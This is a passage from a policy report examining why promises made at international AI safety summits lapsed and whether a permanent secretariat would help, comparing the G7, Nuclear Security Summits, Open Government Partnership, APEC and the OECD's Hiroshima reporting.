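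Hickok and colleagues describe the missing institution accurately, but they write mainly about how little say civil society groups and academics have at the summits, particularly those from outside rich countries. They do not trace any one promise to its end, so they have not shown that a secretariat would have saved it. They also mention the rival causes, warning that without formal monitoring, commitments are open to influence from "the shifting sands of geopolitics and corporate interests". Their warning assumes that monitoring would protect a promise when politics changes, which is the point in dispute.

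Velasco and colleagues were more cautious in their 2025 memo, even though they recommended a core team. They wrote that keeping the participants committed would matter more than "any specific institutional design".

### A change of government in Washington

The Trump administration took office on 20 January 2025 and soon rescinded a Biden order that had sought more safety checks on AI, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). Three weeks after the inauguration, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that AI safety "was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" and that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said America "cannot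 and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on US technology companies.

The US had also tried to change the summit's text. It reportedly set the conditions on existential risk, the environment and the UN that RUSI relayed from The Times. Another Times article, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, reported that the Americans had pushed to remove language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

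If this is why the thresholds lapsed, a secretariat would not have saved them. The new US administration disagreed with the previous one's position on safety, and a reminder from an international official would not have changed its mind. Most of the leading developers are in the US, so a shared threshold that it rejected would have little effect on the models that matter most.

The dates only partly fit this explanation. The Biden administration, which had signed the Seoul statement, was in office for 243 of the 264 days that ministers had to prepare their proposals. Even if all work stopped on the day of the US election in November, ministers would have had more than five months by then. The change in Washington is a good explanation of why nobody revived the thresholds in Paris, but it doesn't explain why no draft had been published.

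The French text also doesn't look like a concession to the US. France kept most of the wording the Americans reportedly objected to, including "inclusive and sustainable" in the title. If French officials had left out thresholds mainly to get the US to sign, they would probably have given way on the other points too. They may have been trying for a compromise, but the statement met only one of the reported American conditions, and that one matched the organisers' own views.

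### Companies and countries in a race

A company that holds back a model for safety reasons may lose customers, investors and staff to one that doesn't. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thezvi relays this argument from Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher. Wildeford warned that companies might use voluntary commitments to look safe and then backtrack. He compared their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the others do.

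thezvi thinks the right comparison is a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, a company would like to keep its promise as long as its rivals keep theirs, and does worst if it is the only one to do so.

What a secretariat could do depends heavily on which game the companies are playing. Suppose that keeping a promise is worth 4 to a company if all its rivals keep it too and 0 if any of them breaks it, while breaking it is always worth 3. The company should keep its promise only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all its rivals will keep theirs. With one rival, it needs 75% confidence in that company. With fifteen rivals, as each original Seoul signatory had, it needs about 98% confidence in each if they decide independently, because 0.98^15 is roughly 0.74. Published checks could raise that confidence.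 In a prisoner's dilemma, where a company does better by breaking its promise whatever its rivals do, the same checks would achieve nothing unless exposure itself harmed the company.

Anthropic's current policy looks more like a stag hunt, since the company will take some measures only if it is confident that competitors are taking them too. But a list of published frameworks wouldn't provide that confidence. Anthropic would need to know what other companies do when a valuable model fails a test, and a small summit staff couldn't find this out unless the companies or their governments chose to help.

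thezvi gives four conditions under which voluntary commitments make sense. The companies must be few enough to hold responsible and willing to cooperate, outsiders must be able to see what they are doing, and someone must be ready to intervene in time. In February 2025 thezvi thought that only the condition about numbers more or less held. A secretariat could help outsiders see more, but it could not make companies willing or stop them.

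Countries compete as well. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) contrasted the hands-off approach of the US with Europe, which was tightening its rules, and China, which was expanding through state-backed companies. European leaders wanted to compete too. According to CSIS, Ursula von der Leyen told the Paris summit that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

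Competition is a strong explanation for why companies weakened their policies, but a less convincing one for why the threshold proposals lapsed. A discussion paper by 27 governments would not have slowed any company, and the same rivals were already competing when they signed in May 2024. Competition may still have made officials reluctant to start work on limits that could one day hold back their own industries.

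### Wording that everyone could sign

Some promises probably lapsed because negotiators had worded them too vaguely. CSIS observed that inviting more than 100 countries to Paris made consensus much more difficult, and negotiators often resolve disagreements by choosing words that nobody objects to. On AI and employment, the signatories recognise "the need to enhance our shared knowledge" in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, which leaves almost nothing for anyone to follow up.

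A secretariat cannot record a due date that the negotiators left out. Negotiators may sometimes omit the date by mistake, and the secretariat's staff could ask for one while the text is still a draft. But negotiators often omit it deliberately, because fewer parties would sign a text with a date.

This explains most of the promises that nobody can check, but not the thresholds. The ministers' wording was cautious, but it set a deadline and described something an official could have written. The scientific report also had the backing of a large and varied group of governments, including China, and its authors delivered it, though late.

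### Hosts with other plans

France had its own reasons for leaving severe risks aside. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks from AI as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". A host with that view would not want to spend a summit discussing the level at which such risks become intolerable.

The French team did not need an international secretariat to follow up on things it wanted. According to Dennis and colleagues, Macron and President Xi Jinping issued a joint declaration in May 2024 confirming that China would take part, and the summit's leaders went to Beijing that November to meet officials and academics.

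Many people also thought the new agenda was better. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green criticised other aspects of the summit but called the move away from talk of existential threats "a welcome shift". eTrade for all found it refreshing that the statement supported the UN while the organisation was under attack. If some sixty governments decided that jobs, access and energy deserved more attention, a secretariat would have been wrong to push them back to Bletchley's agenda. But France could have changed the agenda and still included a paragraph on what had happened to the Seoul proposals.

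The week before the summit, Transformer's article on the leaked draft quoted the ministers' promise on thresholds and pointed out that the draft didn't mention them. The French government did not respond to Transformer's request for comment, and the leaders adopted a statement that still had no thresholds. This suggests that France had not simply forgotten the promise.

A journalist's request was a poor substitute for one from a secretariat, because a journalist has no official standing to ask for proposals and a week was far too short for 27 governments to agree on them. A secretariat could have asked in the autumn of 2024, while the Biden administration was still in office and before the French text was written.

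The companies didn't press the subject either. CSIS reported that many signatories had complied with their Seoul commitments but that none presented its framework at the event. Instead, they talked about innovation and showed new products.

Of these causes, France's preference best explains the silence in Paris. The lack of an owner better explains why nobody published a draft in the preceding eight months, when the signatories still formally supported the promise.

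### Sorting the promises by cause

The table sorts seven promises and policies by what most probably went wrong. Two are not strictly lapses, because governments never promised to mention severe risks in every declaration, and Anthropic publicly explained why it had dropped its pledge to pause. They are useful for comparison because in both cases somebody no longer wanted to continue.

| Promise or policy | What most probably went wrong | What a secretariat could have done |
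|---|---|---|
| Proposals on risk thresholds (Seoul) | No owner in 2024; unwanted by the host and the new US government in 2025 | Asked for a draft in 2024, then recorded who had dropped the work |
| Leaders' plan to report progress on safety science (Seoul) | No owner | Collected contributions and published the report |
| Six companies' missing safety frameworks (Seoul) | Unknown | Asked each company and published its answer |
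| Shared testing standards (Bletchley) | Too vague to check | Asked governments to set a date |
| Network of observatories on jobs (Paris) | Too vague to check | Asked which observatories belonged to it |
| Prominence of severe risks in declarations | Hosts wanted other subjects | Very little |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | The company no longer wished to keep it | Published the change beside the other signatories' policies |

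A secretariat would have been most useful for promises that nobody was responsible for keeping. The clearest example is the leaders' progress report, since the leaders had already agreed to it in principle and the work was mostly clerical. A secretariat could also have written to the companies that had not published frameworks, and might have learned which were late and which had decided not to publish. That information would have been useful even if no further framework appeared.

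A secretariat might well have got the governments to produce a discussion paper on thresholds before the end of 2024. That would have been enough to keep the promise, which was only to develop proposals. Getting the governments to agree on common limits is much harder, and there is little reason to think a few officials could have managed it.

### Why the surviving work is weak evidence

The International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes both had continuing staff, and both survived two changes of host. The staff may be why they lasted, but this pattern alone doesn't prove it.

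But the report and the network had other advantages. Britain ran the report's secretariat and probably paid for much of it. The report was not allowed to recommend policies, so a government could support it without changing anything at home. Governments were already paying for their own institutes in the network, and the institutes worked on methods of measurement, which are less controversial than limits on models. When the US gave up leading the network, Britain was willing to take over. The threshold proposals had no budget or lead government, and they could have led to a government telling one of its most valuable companies to stop.

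Governments also tend to assign staff to work they already want to continue. If Britain had lost interest in the report in 2024, it would presumably have moved the staff elsewhere, and the report would now look like another promise that failed for lack of a secretariat. Staffing could therefore result from political support as much as it helps a commitment survive.

Other cases don't fit the pattern. Government testing has had expert staff since 2023, yet Britain still has no legal right to examine a model before release. No summit staff supported the companies' frameworks, but ten of the sixteen original signatories published one, perhaps helped by the British conference.

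Staff outside government can also keep a subject going. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* describes how, at the Paris summit, the organisation identified a gap in AI assurance (checking whether AI systems can be trusted). It then spent a year on the problem with other groups, released its report in New Delhi, and planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare for Geneva. This is continuity across three hosts, but Partnership on AI had chosen the project itself and didn't need a reluctant minister to act.

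Better evidence would come from comparing two promises with similar political support, cost and difficulty, only one of which had staff. A promise that lost its staff while governments still wanted it would also help. The AI summits have not yet produced a clear example of either.

### Whether reporting makes a promise harder to drop

Supporters of a secretariat can reply that willingness to keep a promise can change. A government or company that would quietly drop a promise may keep it if dropping it means a bad entry in a public report. For this reason, Dennis and colleagues wanted companies to give an update on their safety frameworks at each summit, which they called "a powerful mechanism for regular public scrutiny". Velasco and colleagues add that the early summits strengthened safety teams inside the companies. An employee arguing for another month of tests has a better case if the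 chief executive must soon account for the company's testing in public.

There is some evidence that scrutiny gets companies to disclose information. Google disclosed the British institute's part in testing Gemini 2.5 Pro only when TIME was preparing its report on the parliamentarians' letter. However, the scrutiny did not get the model tested earlier.

However, how much a broken promise hurts a signatory depends on who is watching, so reporting is likely to work best on signatories that are half-willing to comply. Vance made his government's change of course the theme of his speech, and R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised him for rejecting a precautionary approach to regulation. A critical report from a summit secretariat might have pleased the same audience. It would be more worrying for a government that presents itself as a leader on AI safety,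 or for a company that sells to cautious customers.

A secretariat could also help the signatories that still want to continue. If it had publicly recorded in February 2025 that the US was no longer working on thresholds, the other signatories could have decided whether to go on without the US. If they had gone on, they would at least have produced proposals, though these would have carried less weight.

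Negotiators who expect somebody to check and report on their promises may write vaguer ones or stay away. Velasco and colleagues warn that formal rules could deter countries if they are too constraining, and note that hosts' freedom to shape the summits helped to attract senior politicians. They also suggest that the personal efforts of the host countries' leaders might explain the politicians' attendance instead. If a secretariat published harsh grades, countries could make fewer substantial promises at the next summit.

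Governments would accept a duty to explain more readily than being graded. The companies accepted that duty at Seoul, and Anthropic fulfilled it when it dropped the pledge to pause. The ministers who planned the threshold proposals had accepted no such duty, so none of them had to announce that the work had stopped or explain why.

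## What happened in other summit series with and without a permanent staff?

The AI summits are too recent to show what a permanent staff would change. Other summit series have run for longer, and outsiders have counted how many commitments their members kept, but none of these series closely resembles the AI summits. The G7 has no staff of its own, though the OECD's staff oversee a G7 commitment on AI. The Nuclear Security Summits had no staff either, and a group of officials was supposed to carry on the work after they ended. APEC added a secretariat a few years after it began, and the Open Government Partnership employs researchers to check on its members.

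### The G7 and its volunteer scorers

The G7 is a yearly meeting of the leaders of seven large economies and the EU. The presidency passes to a different country each January, and that country runs the meetings and drafts the texts without a common secretariat. The larger G20 works similarly, with a troika of the previous, current and next presidencies to help with the handover.

The G7 Research Group, an outside network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, produces the best-known record of whether G7 members keep their commitments. It has published a compliance report every year since 1996, on a voluntary basis and with no direct funding. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) covers the summit that Canada hosted in June 2025.

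The group lists every commitment the leaders made, 148 at Kananaskis, and picks 20 to assess. Analysts search public sources for what each member did about each one, starting on the day after the summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The group averages these scores and converts the result to a percentage by adding one and dividing by two, so a member that partly kept every promise would score 50%. With eight members and 20 commitments, the analysts made 160 judgements, and the full report runs to 671 pages. Anyone can send in corrections, and the group may change a score if new evidence turns up.

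The Kananaskis summit averaged 80%, down from 90% in 2021 and 2022, 96% in 2023 and 92% in 2024. These figures are high for an informal group whose promises nobody can enforce.

The scale makes the members' record look better than it is, though, because partial compliance gets half credit. Of the 160 scores for Kananaskis, 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial compliance and nine for failure. If only full compliance counted, the result would be 66%.

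Many of the promises were also easy to keep. All eight members received full marks on four commitments: to promote investment in quantum technology, to take actions that support biodiversity, to "enhance border management", and to continue working with poorer countries on infrastructure. Almost any relevant programme would be enough to meet these. The lowest score, 31%, went to the only one of the 20 commitments that required the members to write something together. They had promised a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with criteria that would form "a minimum threshold" for the market. No member fully complied. The roadmap closely resembles the threshold proposals that ministers planned at Seoul, another joint document for which no single government was responsible.

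Compliance also varied by member, from 95% for the EU and 93% for Canada, the host, to 65% for Japan. The US scored 73%, with −1 on three commitments, concerning peace in the Middle East, pressure on Russia and countries in debt. The same president was in office throughout, so a government can stop supporting a commitment even without a change of leadership.

Two of the 20 commitments were about AI. G7 members had promised to sustain investment in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI, and to use AI to build secure and affordable energy systems. Both commitments scored 88% for compliance. Japan and the US only partly complied with the first, and Japan and the UK with the second. Neither commitment concerns severe risks, so the scores are weak evidence of how G7 members would treat a promise to test or limit models.

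The sample is also very small. In *G7 France*, a book published for the 2026 summit, Scott counts a record 70 commitments on AI and other digital technology at Kananaskis. Just over 67% of them, or about 47, were on AI, and the Toronto group scored two of those. Elsewhere, the book puts compliance with digital and AI commitments at 94% for the 2024 summit. It gives a long-run average of 74%, compared with 78% for all subjects. The 74% figure is hard to believe, since the lowest the book reports for any one summit is 72% and several are above 90%.

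The Toronto scale matches the half-credit rule used to score the sixteen original Seoul companies. Under that rule the companies scored 50%, well below any recent G7 summit. But they had to write a new and fairly demanding document, and G7 members scored below 50% when they had to do the same.

The G7's experience suggests that a summit series can have regular, detailed public scoring without a secretariat, as long as somebody is willing to do the work unpaid. But nobody has assessed the other 128 promises from Kananaskis, and no government has to answer the scorers' questions. The scorers also publish an interim report around the time the presidency changes hands. Average compliance rose from 75% in that report to 80% in June 2026, but this could easily be because members had five more months to act.

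### The Nuclear Security Summits and their national pledges

The Nuclear Security Summits resemble the AI summits more closely. President Obama proposed them in 2009 to keep terrorists from obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the materials needed for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016. As in the AI series, countries took turns hosting, sherpas prepared the texts, and the promises were voluntary.

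The organisers' main innovation was to ask each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific action that the country would take or had recently taken. Each government could choose something it was able to do, without needing fifty others to agree. Ukraine, for example, pledged in 2010 to remove all its highly enriched uranium by 2012. It met that deadline, so the material was gone when the conflict over Crimea broke out. From 2012, groups of countries also brought "gift baskets", joint pledges that any country could propose and that were optional to sign.

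Governments kept most of the pledges they made at the first Nuclear Security Summit. A year after the summit, the Arms Control Association's *Report on Status of NSS Commitments* (2011) found that they had completed about 60% of them. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) put the figure at about 80% of 67 pledges in March 2012, just before the second summit, in Seoul. A later report with the same title (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) found that governments had fulfilled more than 90% of 60 pledges by the time of the Seoul summit. The last two estimates both come to about 54 completed pledges, so most of the disagreement may be over what counted as a pledge.

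The 90% may overstate the first summit's effect, because some house gifts were already complete when leaders announced them and others sped up plans that governments had held for years. The figure also covers only that summit, whose 60 pledges were about 6% of the more than 935 commitments countries made over the whole series. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) reports that total but gives no overall completion rate.

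Still, Cann and colleagues report that countries recovered or eliminated more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The number of countries holding material that could be used in a weapon fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 by the end of 2015. In the same period, 26 participants ratified an amendment that strengthened the main treaty on protecting nuclear material.

Reporting was voluntary, and at an early planning meeting for the 2012 summit, countries rejected a proposed template for progress reports. They objected to reporting on non-binding promises made at ad hoc meetings, and many thought that good security required secrecy. Yet more than 90% of participants published a progress report in 2012, and again in 2014. Only Egypt submitted no report in either year. Because countries had not agreed on a format, the reports varied widely in quality, but many were longer and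 clearer in 2014.

Cann and colleagues attribute much of this to leaders expecting to meet again in two years and not wanting to look weak on security in front of the others. The AI summits also use the next meeting as a deadline, but the nuclear summits kept the same subject from host to host, so a leader who had promised to remove uranium could expect somebody to ask about it. The ministers who promised threshold proposals at the AI summit in Seoul could not expect the same in Paris.

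### What the nuclear contact group achieved

The leaders knew in 2016 that the pressure would disappear after the last summit, and they made two arrangements to replace it. One was the Nuclear Security Contact Group, which brought together the senior officials who had prepared the summits. Canada led it first and then Jordan, with Hungary and Argentina to follow. Its founding statement, published in the papers of the Obama administration (2016), tasked it with "promoting and assessing implementation" of the commitments, including national pledges and gift baskets. The group could also recommend another summit. No AI summit has given any group a comparable job.

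The Stanley Foundation (2016) listed the contact group among the summit innovations that would probably endure. But two years later, in an essay published by Kutchesfahani and colleagues, Laura Holgate, the former American sherpa, wrote that working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". She thought the group would have trouble finding the right mix of former sherpas, ambassadors and newcomers to pass on what the first generation knew.

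By June 2025 the group was "moribund", according to *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities* (Holgate, 2025). Governments had turned eleven joint pledges from the summits into documents at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) so that any country could join them, but most of those were dormant too. Only the pledge on insider threats had gained a new country in five years.

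The other arrangement was a set of action plans for five existing bodies, including the IAEA, the UN and INTERPOL. Some of these have large permanent staffs, so the plans tested whether a summit series can hand its work to an existing organisation. Almost four years after the last summit, Roth and Bunn found in *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans* that the plans mostly endorsed work already under way, and that none of the five bodies had taken on a substantial part of the summits' role.

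Leaders had expected the IAEA to take a stronger role, but spending by its nuclear security division fell from €38 million in 2016–17 to €24 million in 2018–19. Its ministerial meeting in December 2016 consisted of five-minute statements with no real discussion, and countries made no major new commitments there. Part of the trouble was that some IAEA members had not been invited to the summits and didn't want decisions made there to drive the agency's work. Russia made a similar complaint when it stayed away from the 2016 summit, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on peace and security. It objected that small groups of states were writing guidelines that much broader organisations would then have to follow.

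INTERPOL did better, perhaps because the people who drafted its plan worked closely with its staff and wrote down what the organisation already wanted to do. The staff used the plan as a guide to future work and as proof of high-level support.

Lack of staff alone does not explain the contact group's decline. Holgate describes a pandemic that moved money and attention towards biological threats, a collapse in relations between the US and Russia, shrinking budgets, and deep American cuts to the programmes that had driven much of the work. The US and Russia had jointly led another of the five bodies, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, and its members suspended it when the two could no longer work together. A secretariat would have faced the same problems. Still, the contact group consisted of a rotating chair and officials with other jobs, which is closer to a troika than to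 a secretariat, and it went quiet within nine years.

The results that lasted were mostly those that needed no upkeep. Uranium that has left a country does not come back when officials lose interest, but training, peer reviews and regular reporting need continued effort. Most of the AI commitments also need continued effort. For example, a company that publishes a safety framework has to assess every new model against it.

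### The Open Government Partnership and its paid checkers

The Open Government Partnership was built to check on its members. Member governments write an action plan with civil society groups, usually every two years, listing reforms such as publishing contracts or revealing who owns companies. A support unit helps them, and a separate Independent Reporting Mechanism then assesses each country's plan, using experts from that country. According to the Center for American Progress (2016), civil society representatives hold half of the 22 seats on the steering committee, and the partnership's budget was $3.4 million in 2014.

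The partnership has had much that the AI summits lack, including staff, written plans with dates and a standing body of assessors. In the 18 months after the assessment mechanism began, its researchers reported on 43 countries. According to the Open Government Partnership's (2019) summary of those reports, one group of countries had completed or made good progress on many of their commitments, but a larger group had completed less than half.

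Later figures are better, but a great deal still goes undone. The Open Government Partnership's *OGP Data Dashboard* gives the results for all the commitments that its researchers have assessed:

| What the researchers judged | Commitments assessed | Share that met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Could change the status quo | 4,615 | 40% |
| Substantially or fully completed | 3,055 | 60% |
| Made government significantly more open | 2,537 | 23% |

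More than 1,200 of the 3,055 commitments assessed for completion were not substantially complete, even though each government had chosen its own commitments and knew that someone would check them. Checking is also slow. In May 2025 the Open Government Partnership listed 5,604 commitments but had completion ratings for only 3,307 (59%), though some of the others were probably too recent to assess.

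The partnership's 60% and the G7's 80% measure different things, so the gap does not show that members behave better without a secretariat. The partnership's researchers checked whether a government had finished a particular reform, while the Toronto group gives half marks for work in progress. Stricter scorers with more time nearly always find more failures. Counting only full compliance, the G7 scores 66%, close to the partnership's figure, and the G7's promises were on the whole vaguer.

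The last row of the table may matter more than the middle one. The share of commitments that governments completed was well over twice the share that opened up government to a significant degree. Schuman (2025) gave an example of this gap in *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report*, a message to a mailing list on open government. The American government had met many of its objectives, but he said these were mostly tasks it had already set itself, and the next administration reversed what it had achieved. A high completion rate can mean only that governments promised what they were going to do anyway. The same objection applies to the G7's scores and to the nuclear house gifts.

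The Open Government Partnership's *When More Is More* (2018) reported that a commitment's design was "highly predictive" of whether it would have early results, and that implementation was the main obstacle in only a minority of countries. If that holds for AI summits, helping negotiators word commitments in the weeks before a summit is worth at least as much of a secretariat's time as sending reminders in the months afterwards. The link between design and results is a correlation, however, and a government that is serious about a reform will probably both describe it clearly and carry it out.

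The Open Government Partnership's assessors have continued their work. Its *Independent Reporting Mechanism Accountability Report 2025/26* records 48 publications in a year, produced with the help of 80 researchers, reviewers, copywriters and translators. That is a much bigger operation than anything the nuclear contact group had, although it serves many more governments.

### APEC's late secretariat

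The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, or APEC, is a clear precedent for adding permanent staff to a series that began without any. Ministers from twelve economies first met in Canberra in 1989. In 1992 they agreed to create a secretariat, which opened in Singapore in 1993. A different member still hosts each year and sets the priorities, and member governments lend the secretariat many of its professional staff.

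So members of an informal series can add a permanent office without making their promises legally binding or taking the agenda away from the host. But APEC's record gives little reason to expect that such an office will make members keep their promises. At Bogor in Indonesia in 1994, leaders set the goal of free and open trade in the region by 2010 for industrialised economies and 2020 for developing ones. APEC had a secretariat throughout, yet its members still had tariffs and other barriers in 2020. They did review their progress that year and adopt a new vision to follow the Bogor goal, which is more than any AI summit has done for the promises of an earlier one.

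### The OECD and the Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, is the closest comparison in subject. It produced a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. At first nobody collected information on who was following the code, a weakness it shared with the companies' promises at Seoul.

The G7 then turned to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries with a permanent secretariat in Paris. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7's digital working group asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code, according to the UK government (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with companies in mid-2024, and its *Shaping trustworthy AI* dates the official launch to the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The questions follow the code's eleven actions and cover how an organisation assesses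 and manages risks, reports incidents and shares information, as the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names the thirteen developers that promised to take part in the first round. The deadline was 15 April 2025. The OECD's list of reports shows April submissions from eleven of them and from an unnamed American organisation, probably Google. Amazon's report followed on 31 October, more than six months late. All thirteen therefore seem to have done what they promised, a better result than any reviewer found for the Seoul frameworks. However, filling in a questionnaire is much easier than deciding when to stop developing a model.

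The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced the first 19 reports in April 2025, and there were 25 by the end of the year. In May 2026, under the French presidency, the OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire, with separate questions for organisations that develop models and those that only use them. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, and set a deadline of 1 September for reports to be used in its next review.

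By 19 November 2026 the list had grown by 35 reports to 60, several of them second reports from the same organisation. Of the 55 organisations that the OECD named as having pledged, 20 had a report from 2026 on the list. The other 35, including Amazon, Mistral AI, SoftBank and Preferred Networks, may still file, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and the September date applied only to the review. Fifteen organisations that the OECD had not named as having pledged also filed, including Anthropic, Hitachi and the Japanese telecoms company NTT.

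Six of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul have filed at least one report: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and, most likely, Google. Meta, xAI and the Chinese signatories do not appear by name. The list of filers also includes RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The OECD wanted to broaden participation, especially among smaller firms, and has succeeded. But the total of 60 reports is a very poor guide to how the developers of the most powerful models behave.

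The OECD says that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Filing a report does not mean that the OECD endorses an organisation's practices or certifies that it follows the code. A company could describe a testing process that its staff ignore, and its report would still appear beside the others. The OECD's own analysis compares what organisations say about themselves.

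This still has some value. All the organisations answer a common set of questions, so readers can compare their answers more easily than the safety frameworks, which each company laid out as it liked. A company also takes a greater risk by publishing a false statement under its own name than by staying silent. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework* relays participants' feedback that the exercise had internal benefits, although companies that chose to take part are likely to think well of it.

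The OECD also now hosts the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada started as a separate initiative. The OECD's programme of work with the partnership includes a contribution to the Trusted AI Commons, one of three voluntary initiatives from the New Delhi summit. The summit's declaration did not assign anyone to continue work on the Commons, so this is a rare case of a permanent staff taking on work that an AI summit left unfinished.

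### What research says about informal bodies and their staff

Governments have often decided against setting up a secretariat. Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal explained why in *Organization without Delegation* (2013), a study of what they call informal intergovernmental organisations. Members of these organisations share explicit expectations and meet regularly but have no founding treaty or independent secretariat. The G7 and G20 are standard examples.

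In their account, states choose an informal body when they want to keep control. It can act quickly, costs little to run and leaves each government free to change course. Sensitive information stays with the governments, and there are no officials to develop views or ambitions of their own. States prefer a formal organisation when they want to bind one another, need collective oversight, or have routine work that a central staff can do more cheaply. On this view, the founders of the AI summits might have chosen to go without a secretariat even if they had thought about it for longer. It also implies that the choice should change as the work changes. An informal body suits a first meeting about an unfamiliar danger, but checking dozens of promises every year is the sort of routine work for which states usually hire staff. Snidal later co-wrote, with Velasco and colleagues, the 2025 memo that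 recommended a small core team for the AI summits.

Creating an organisation does not guarantee that it will achieve much. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined international economic organisations over several decades and sorted them by whether they were still active and making progress towards their stated goals. About 52% were alive, meaning they did both, and about 10% were dead. The remaining 38% were what Gray called zombies, which continued to operate but made little progress.

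Gray found that organisations were more likely to stay alive if their secretariats could attract capable people and had some freedom to make policy. This is the best scholarly evidence that staff matter, but she compared formal organisations with one another, so her finding concerns how good and how independent the staff are. She did not test what happens when an informal series hires a few people. Capable officials may also prefer to work for organisations that are already doing well.

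By her result, officials with no freedom to act are more likely to end up running a zombie, yet Vabulas and Snidal say governments avoid secretariats partly because they don't want officials with a will of their own. Governments would easily accept a team that may only file papers for the next host, but it might not achieve much.

### Memory, reporting and compliance

The cases differ in too many ways to add up, but they can be set side by side.

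| Series | Permanent staff | Who checks | Result | Main limit as a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | None | Volunteers in Toronto | 80% for 2025, or 66% counting full compliance only | Scorers covered 20 of 148 promises |
| Nuclear Security Summits | None | Governments' own reports and outside groups | Over 90% of 60 early pledges met in two years; contact group moribund by 2025 | Governments controlled most of what they promised |
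| Open Government Partnership | Support unit and reporting mechanism | Experts in each country | 60% of 3,055 commitments substantially or fully completed | Domestic reforms, chosen by each government |
| APEC | Small secretariat since 1993 | Members, with the secretariat's help | Trade goal for 2020 reviewed but not fully met | Trade, with no count of promises kept |
| Hiroshima reports | The OECD's | Nobody verifies the answers | 60 reports; 20 of 55 named pledgers filed in 2026 | A questionnaire, not a limit on conduct |

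Permanent staff make the clearest difference to institutional memory. The Hiroshima code has passed through the presidencies of Japan, Italy, Canada and France, and more organisations were reporting on it at the end of that period than at the start. The nuclear contact group had an explicit mandate to follow up commitments and the support of many governments, but it depended on officials who moved on. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two cases and the nuclear group faced less favourable international politics.

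A secretariat is useful for reporting but not essential. The Toronto volunteers have kept going for three decades without one, and nearly every country at the nuclear summits wrote a progress report even though they had refused to make reporting mandatory. But those reports had no common format, and countries no longer wrote them regularly once the leaders stopped meeting, while the partnership's assessors and the OECD could continue from year to year.

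None of the cases shows that a secretariat makes governments or companies keep more of their promises. The highest scores belong to series without one, but those scores come from more lenient scoring, easier promises and, at the nuclear summits, leaders who expected to face one another again in two years. The partnership has the most thorough checking, yet two in five of its commitments still go unfinished. That share might be higher without the checking, but nobody has made the comparison.

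The Hiroshima code comes closest to a before-and-after test. For more than a year, companies had no organised way to report publicly on what they were doing about it. Within three months of the OECD launching a reporting system, 19 organisations had publicly answered a common set of questions. The change affected what they disclosed, but an unverified questionnaire cannot show whether any of them tested a model more carefully as a result.

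## What would a standing team do between two summits?

A standing team is the smallest form of secretariat, a few people who stay on from one summit to the next. Most of their work would be clerical: writing letters, keeping to a schedule and filing the replies. In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues expected a secretariat to track commitments and make sure somebody followed up on them. They also wanted ministers and technical officials to meet between summits, partly to check progress on earlier promises.

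Others have asked for much the same. On 6 May 2026 the Global Network Initiative and a law centre in Delhi held an online workshop with Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, which was helping to plan the Geneva summit. More than 65 people from civil society, research, companies and governments took part. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), they wanted a public register of commitments with named owners and timelines, reviews between summits and some independent monitoring, but not "a new bureaucracy".

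### Keeping the register

A commitment register is a public list that gives each commitment's wording, responsible party, due date, evidence and status. To start one, the team would read every text from past summits, including annexes and chair's statements, and pick out the commitments. This would take patience but little special access, because the texts are public.

A team that keeps a register of commitments needs a mandate, because deciding what counts as a commitment is a matter of judgement. A ministry that wrote "we plan to collaborate" may object to being listed as having made one. It would help if the team included every sentence in which a named party says it will do something, and copied it exactly. The UK government's press release after Seoul, for example, made the threshold promise sound firmer than it was. A register based on that release would list 27 countries as having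 broken a promise they never made.

Even organisations that follow the series closely get details wrong. Partnership on AI wrote of what governments had agreed "in London", though the summit was at Bletchley Park, about 50 miles away, and the Global Network Initiative dated the first summit to 2024 instead of 2023. These errors are harmless, but they show how quickly people lose track of basic facts when there is no common place to look them up.

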